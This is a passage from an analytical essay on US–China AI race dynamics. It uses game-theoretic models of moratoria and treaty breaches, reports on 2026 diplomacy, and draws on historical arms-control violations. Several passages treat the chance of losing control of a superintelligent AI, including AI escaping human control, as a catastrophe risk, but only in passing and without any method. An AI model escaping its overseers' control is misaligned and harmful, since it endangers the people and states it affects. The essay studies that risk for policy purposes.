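Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest on how bad a loss of control would be. Losing control of an AI that could overwhelm any army would be a disaster, but that doesn't make losing control likely.

A fast takeoff makes losing control of AI more likely, but a decisive strategic advantage might not require one. In RAND's economic model, a lead could grow for a decade, which would leave far more time for safety research. Katzke and Futerman answer that rivals would see such a lead coming and would copy the technology or intervene. A slow route to dominance may therefore carry less risk of losing control than a very fast and secret one, but give rivals more time to attack.

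A narrow AI could also be an exception. Katzke and Futerman expect a decisive AI to be an autonomous agent that pursues goals, but a system that found a rival's submarines by analysing sensor data wouldn't need to be one. Such a system would be easier to control than a superintelligence and could frighten the rival just as much.

So the three dangers don't always increase together. The worst combination is a rapid takeoff that rivals can see, which is close to what many advocates of racing expect. It is the worst because the leader has little time to make its AI safe and its rivals have good reason to attack.

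### When would each state prefer a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad losing control would have to be for self-interested states to hold back. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. One of them eventually builds superintelligence. A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states score −C.

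In the model, a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and one that paused has no chance of it. The 15% is the modellers' judgement, based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more.

Racing improves a state's odds of winning. How much it helps depends on σ, which measures how unpredictable the contest is. If p is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, a state prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses if

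C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × p − 1

It prefers to pause even if the rival races when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × p − 1

The table applies these formulas to a few cases. W is 1, meaning the winner takes everything, and σ is 0.1 unless the table gives another value. The small lead is two-thirds of the boost a state gets from racing.

| Situation | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
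|---|---|---|
| Two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Two equal states, less predictable contest (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Two equal states, smaller prize (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| State with a small lead | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| State slightly behind | 2.8 | 13.4 |

In the first row, two equal states both race if they estimate C to be below 1.6, and both pause if they estimate it to be above 8.9. In between, each prefers to do whatever the other does, so the result depends on whether they trust each other. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races, because the state that is behind can only hope to catch up by cutting corners.

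The model probably overstates how attractive a moratorium is to the leader. When both states pause in the model, someone still builds superintelligence safely, usually the leader, whereas under a real moratorium nobody would build it. If a state valued that stalemate half as much as victory, and was certain to win by racing alone, it would hold back only when C was above about 2.3, whether it was ahead or behind.

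Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins. A high σ makes restraint easier because cutting corners then improves a state's odds of winning by less.

Rendall and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, citing opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that his administration worries about whether superintelligence would be safe. Their paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

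### Why a government might go ahead anyway

A government can take these dangers seriously and still think a rival's victory would be worse. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk for the same reason.

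The 20% in this example isn't fixed. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back. The example also ignores the possibility that China gets there first even if the United States races.

Other governments might think the risk is small. Nobody can prove them wrong in advance, and the most optimistic government is the one most likely to act. Suppose two governments each have a 40% chance of getting the decisive AI and value a catastrophe at −200. If one thinks the risk of catastrophe is 30% and the other thinks it is 10%, only the second has a reason to break the agreement, but its breach endangers both countries.

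Katzke and Futerman think that the dangers turn the race into a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. They score mutual restraint at 10 and a mutual race at 1. Their table swaps the other two scores, but they imply in the text that racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0. On these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even far from perfect inspections could be enough.

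That result depends on scoring a successful solo race at only 2. A government that was confident of controlling its AI might score it at 11, and would then race even if it completely trusted its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

In the repeated game, fear that a rival will break the agreement could still be a reason to break it first, even if the prize lost most of its appeal. With a 40% chance of getting the decisive AI, moving first was worth 91, compared with 60 for restraint. A 20% risk of catastrophe cuts the 91 to 62, so a government that trusted its rival would have almost nothing to gain from a breach. But a catastrophe would hurt both countries, so the same risk also cuts the value of moving second, from 11 to −4. Moving first is still worth 66 more than moving second, down from 80.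 A government that saw even a 10% chance of its rival breaking the agreement would value restraint at about 54, less than the 62 it would get by moving first.

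## Would the temptation disappear if there were no decisive prize?

States might still be tempted to break an agreement even if no lead in AI could become decisive. Governments act on what they believe about a prize, and they may also cheat for gains far short of world domination. A state that believed there was no decisive prize would seem to have no special reason to cheat as it neared a breakthrough, so its temptation might never peak.

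In the repeated game from earlier, a prize of 200 justified a breach if the chance of winning it was above 21%. A government could think the prize probably doesn't exist and still put its chance of winning above 21%. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), and an 80% chance that it would win the DSA if so. Its overall chance is then 24%, which makes a breach seem worth about 65, compared with 60 for restraint. If the prize turns out not to exist, the government has given up an agreement worth 60 for a breach worth about 26.

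### What American leaders say about winning

In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he said almost the same on 20 November, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages much of the relationship with China, said, also on 20 November, that the United States had to stay ahead. The Trump administration had already called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

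None of these statements explains what the winner would win. Trump might mean lasting control over China, or he might mean that American companies would make most of the money. He told Fox News he was open to reasonable regulation of AI, but not if it would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", which suggests that money is at least part of what he means.

A government's actions are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements, especially when those actions involve a sacrifice. A government convinced that AI would permanently settle the balance of power would be unlikely to let its companies sell a rival the chips to build it. Yet the United States lets Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under licence, and Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government isn't consistently racing. The evidence isn't conclusive, because officials might think that selling second-best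 chips keeps China dependent on American suppliers. On 16 November the Commerce Department also tightened the rules, including those for chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The evidence is stronger that people around President Biden took a DSA seriously. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The administration restricted chip exports at a real cost to American companies. But the first big restrictions came in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and an official could have supported them for ordinary military reasons.

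In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, so a seven-month lead would allow a slowdown of at most seven months. He warned that if China led in AI, it would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, replies in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts this danger without showing how it would come about. A country can lead in AI models but be behind in robotics, or lead in hacking but have too few factories to build the drones. Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI could escape human control while assuming that the same AI would obey the Chinese government.

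The contradiction is smaller than Bauschard makes it, because Amodei does say that Chinese projects would risk losing control. He fears what would happen if they got lucky. The missing steps are a more serious problem, and they are much the same ones that a DSA would require. But Amodei's argument could still persuade a government that had never considered them. On his reasoning, the United States could agree to only as much delay as its lead allowed, unless it was sure that China was slowing down too.

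### Who promoted the race story?

Companies with something to sell have helped spread the idea of a race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win the "AI War". Scale had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. According to Transformer, it now manages more than $1.5 billion.

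Defence contractors used the story to ask for a larger military AI budget, Anthropic to ask for stricter chip controls, and others to oppose regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

A person can profit from a belief and still be sincere, or right. Aschenbrenner's fund is what someone who believed his essays would probably set up. The companies also weren't the only source of the idea. Transformer traces part of it to researchers worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and to think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with the same worry. (The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

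If governments now believe the story, who started it hardly matters for an agreement. But a government that repeats it mainly to please companies might drop it when the companies want something else, such as permission to sell chips to China.

### What does China seem to want?

In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which alarmed many people in Washington. Its more recent plans put much more weight on adoption. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for more than 70% uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

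Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has concluded that American actors created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. He also co-wrote the paper that Transformer's article is based on, so the two sources aren't independent.

Public silence is weak evidence, since a government planning to rush to superintelligence in secret wouldn't announce it. China's purchases are more informative. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it wants to build its own chips, which he thinks are many years behind. A government that expected the next two years to be decisive would presumably buy every good chip it could get. China seems to have preferred self-sufficiency to speed, although it may also fear that the United States could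 cut off the supply.

If Chinese leaders expect most of the benefits to come from adoption, they would lose little from a cap on training more powerful models, and would have more reason to break a limit on deploying AI than to break that cap. But their view could change. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing.

### What security officials told OpenAI

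Most evidence about official beliefs comes from speeches, but interviews can be more useful. For *AI and International Security*, a paper OpenAI published in February 2026, Jason Pruet and three colleagues interviewed senior national security figures. No interviewee was confident that they could predict how AI would affect international security or that they knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

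Many of the interviewees thought adoption would determine how much AI mattered. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an army that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, stressed the importance of being first, but the enormous prize he described was economic rather than military. He thought a country that quietly developed something like fusion power or a $500 electric car could "own the economy of the world".

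The interviewees knew they were speaking to an AI company, and the people quoted are mostly American. Still, the interviews make it hard to believe that the American security establishment shares one settled view of a decisive prize. That could help an agreement, because officials who aren't sure a prize exists have less reason to break it. But uncertain officials can also change their minds quickly. One impressive demonstration by an AI laboratory might raise a government's estimate of the chance of a DSA from 5% to 30% within weeks, and temptation would then peak even if the demonstration was misleading.

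### Fear without certainty

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine what a rival might do under this uncertainty. They think it far from clear that a DSA is possible, but they expect other governments to take the threat more seriously as AI improves. A frightened government might attack to stop the United States from gaining a DSA. It would most fear what Patell and Guest call "trampling", in which a state uses its DSA to threaten another country's survival.

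To be sure of being trampled, a rival would have to believe that a DSA is possible, that the United States is about to get one and that the United States would use it in this way. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of being trampled is 12.5%. Suppose a strike on American data centres would certainly stop the project but had a 10% chance of starting a war as bad as being trampled. The rival would then do better to strike, even though it thinks it would probably be safe if it did nothing.

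By the same arithmetic, a little reassurance might be enough to prevent a strike. If the United States could persuade its rival that the third chance was only 30%, the danger would fall to 7.5% and the strike would no longer be worthwhile. Patell and Guest call this kind of reassurance "restraint", meaning a credible promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival rather than a limit on building it.

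Such a promise is hard to make credible, for two reasons. One is what they call the power shift problem. Concern for its reputation might no longer hold back a state that had gained a DSA, so an aggressive government could promise restraint and break its promise once it had the DSA. The other is the type shift problem. Even if today's American leaders are sincere, their successors may not be, or the same people may change once they have so much power.

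Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, and changing how the American government controls its most powerful systems. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make trampling very difficult or impossible, though the most effective ones depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They admit that these measures probably wouldn't reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain a DSA and wanted to use it.

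Private companies make the problem worse, because a commercial breakthrough could frighten a rival country even if the company's own government had nothing to do with it. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the win as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest write about war, but the same fear could lead a government to break an agreement even if it did not expect to gain a decisive advantage itself.

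### The talks that began in September 2026

The United States and China have started to discuss AI, but they haven't agreed to limit its development. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

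On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet. The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

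When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent reported a further understanding that AI should never carry out major military actions without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned only preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control, with no specific military limits. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. He and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

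These talks haven't created a restraint agreement, so they can't show whether either state would resist the temptation to break one. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. Talks could still reduce the danger Patell and Guest describe, because a government that can ask its rival about an alarming incident is less likely to mistake an accident or a commercial product for the start of a bid for dominance.

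### When ordinary gains are enough

If everybody knows there is no decisive prize, whether a breach is worthwhile depends on how much the cheat gains during the breach and how long the other side takes to respond. In the repeated game, restraint brings a payoff of 3 in every three-month period and an open race brings 1. The table shows the payoff a breach would have to bring in each period to be worthwhile.

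| Time before the rival responds | Gain needed per period | Compared with restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 21.5 | 7.2 times |
| 1 year | 11.8 | 3.9 times |
| 2 years | 6.9 | 2.3 times |
| 3 years | 5.4 | 1.8 times |
| 6 years | 3.8 | 1.3 times |

A state can therefore profit from cheating steadily for small gains over many years. A brief breach might also be worthwhile if a breakthrough is valuable enough in the short time before the rival catches up. The temptation to cheat would then peak without a decisive prize, as it does during a boom in Rotemberg and Saloner's cartels, where the cheat never gains permanent control of the market.

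Three states that broke or left arms agreements in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries suggest which of these is more common.

### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, which came into force in 1975. The Soviet government had been working on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it greatly expanded the work after signing. Much of it took place at Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

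New science had some influence on the timing. In the early 1970s, biologists in the West were learning to move genes from one organism to another. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, persuaded the country's leaders that the new biology could produce better weapons, such as bacteria that resisted antibiotics. He also wanted money for a science in which his country had fallen far behind. Like the AI companies, he had both a real argument about national security and an interest in the outcome.

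Soviet leaders had no good reason to think that biological weapons would be decisive, because they already had thousands of nuclear warheads. Historians still argue about how the armed forces meant to use the biological weapons. Fear of American cheating played some part in the programme. Ken Alibek, who helped to run it and moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme of their own, although they had ended theirs.

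The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet programme stayed largely secret for years. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Even then, the American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private and didn't restart their own programmes.

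### Japan and the naval treaties

Japan's case is different because it left the Washington Naval Treaty openly and legally. The 1922 treaty let Japan have three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States had. Many Japanese naval officers thought they needed at least 70% of the American navy's strength to defend their country, and by 1934 their government was demanding equality.

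The treaty's notice deadline and Japanese politics determined when Japan withdrew. The treaty ran until the end of 1936, and any member that wanted to leave then had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. By then, officers who opposed the treaties had gained control of naval policy, and Japan's conquest of Manchuria had damaged its relations with the other members.

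Japan also kept some of its plans and violations secret. Several of its cruisers had exceeded the treaty's weight limit, and in October 1934, before Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, the naval staff asked for designs for a new kind of battleship. The result was the *Yamato*, almost twice as heavy as the treaty allowed, with the largest guns ever put on a battleship. The planners hoped for a lasting advantage in quality, because American ships of that size wouldn't fit through the Panama Canal. But no technical breakthrough had forced Japan to leave when it did, and construction started only in November 1937, after the treaty had expired.

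Ending the limits did Japan more harm than good. The United States could build far more ships, and in 1940 Congress approved a huge expansion of its navy. By 1941 Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's strength to about 30% by 1944, which gave them a reason to go to war soon. The *Yamato* was also a poor investment because aircraft had made battleships vulnerable. American planes sank it in 1945.

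### Russia's forbidden missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the mid-2000s Russian leaders were complaining that the treaty bound them while neighbours such as China could build these missiles. According to American intelligence, Russia began flight tests of a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. Russia denies that the missile's range exceeds 500 kilometres.

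The United States says Russia disguised its development of a banned missile, the 9M729, as legal testing. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at more than 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher at less than 500. Each test could pass as legal, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

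Russia's gain was modest. Cruise missiles were an old technology, and the treaty already let Russia put similar ones on ships and planes. Launchers on trucks were cheaper and easier to hide. Nothing suggests that the programme's timing depended on a breakthrough.

About six years passed between the first tests and the American government's public accusation in July 2014, and the United States didn't leave the treaty until August 2019, five years later. In the repeated game, a breach with no decisive prize was worthwhile if it went unanswered for five and a half years. That period runs until the other side responds, not just until it discovers the breach, and in this case it lasted about eleven years. Governments may hesitate to give up an agreement that still has some value to them, or want to convince their allies first, so a cheat can expect some delay even after being discovered.

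### What three cases can't prove

All three governments wanted better weapons or more freedom to build them, and none was about to gain control of the world. So a state doesn't need a decisive prize to break or leave an agreement. These cases can't show how often this happens, because they were chosen as examples of states breaking or leaving agreements. The United States gave up its biological weapons and didn't secretly rebuild them, and many other states have kept arms agreements they could have broken.

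These cases also don't rule out that a decisive prize would produce a peak. No government in them thought it was a few months away from lasting dominance, so nobody knows what their leaders would have done if they had. Secrecy also distorts the record, because historians can study only the breaches that came to light. Any breach that never did would be evidence that cheating can stay hidden even longer than in the known cases.

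The treaties' weak inspections make the comparison with AI uncertain in both directions. Inspectors can find a large AI data centre far more easily than a germ laboratory. But they still have to work out what the data centre is computing, whereas a biologist would have recognised a fermenter full of anthrax immediately.

### What AI could offer short of domination

AI offers many ordinary gains, and they would tempt governments in different ways. Commercial gains are large but hard to make in secret, because a company has to sell its product to profit from it. A government might let its companies train models beyond the limit by too little for customers to notice. If it wanted much more, it would probably demand looser rules or leave, as Japan did. The trillions of dollars that Trump mentioned are a reason for a government to refuse a strict agreement or, if it signed one, to try to weaken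 it every year.

Intelligence agencies have more to gain from steady cheating, because they don't need to sell anything and their discoveries are often worth more if kept secret. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s. The agency kept it secret until 1997, although American academics published the idea in the meantime. OpenAI's paper leaves open whether AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre that outsiders can barely observe. If it could, an agency might run a forbidden model for years and use it only where the results looked like ordinary spying. The stolen secrets would keep some of their value even after the other side discovered the cheating.

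Military cheating might look more like Russia's missile tests. A state could develop several permitted systems separately, such as a model for planning and a network of drones, then combine them into a system the agreement prohibits. It might also keep a person in the chain of command who approves whatever the AI recommends. Without a definition of human involvement, its rival would have trouble proving that this broke the Shenzhen understanding.

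Steady cheating of this kind doesn't depend on a breakthrough, but a breakthrough could suddenly make it more attractive. OpenAI's paper describes "spiky" AI, a possibility between smooth progress and an abrupt jump, in which AI has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas such as hacking. Suppose a state came close to building a model that could break into most of its rival's government networks. If the rival would notice and respond within six months, the model would have to be worth about seven times as much as the agreement while the breach lasted to justify the breach, and a hacking tool probably wouldn't be worth that much. If the rival needed two years, the model would have to be worth only a little over twice as much, and an intelligence agency might well believe that it was.
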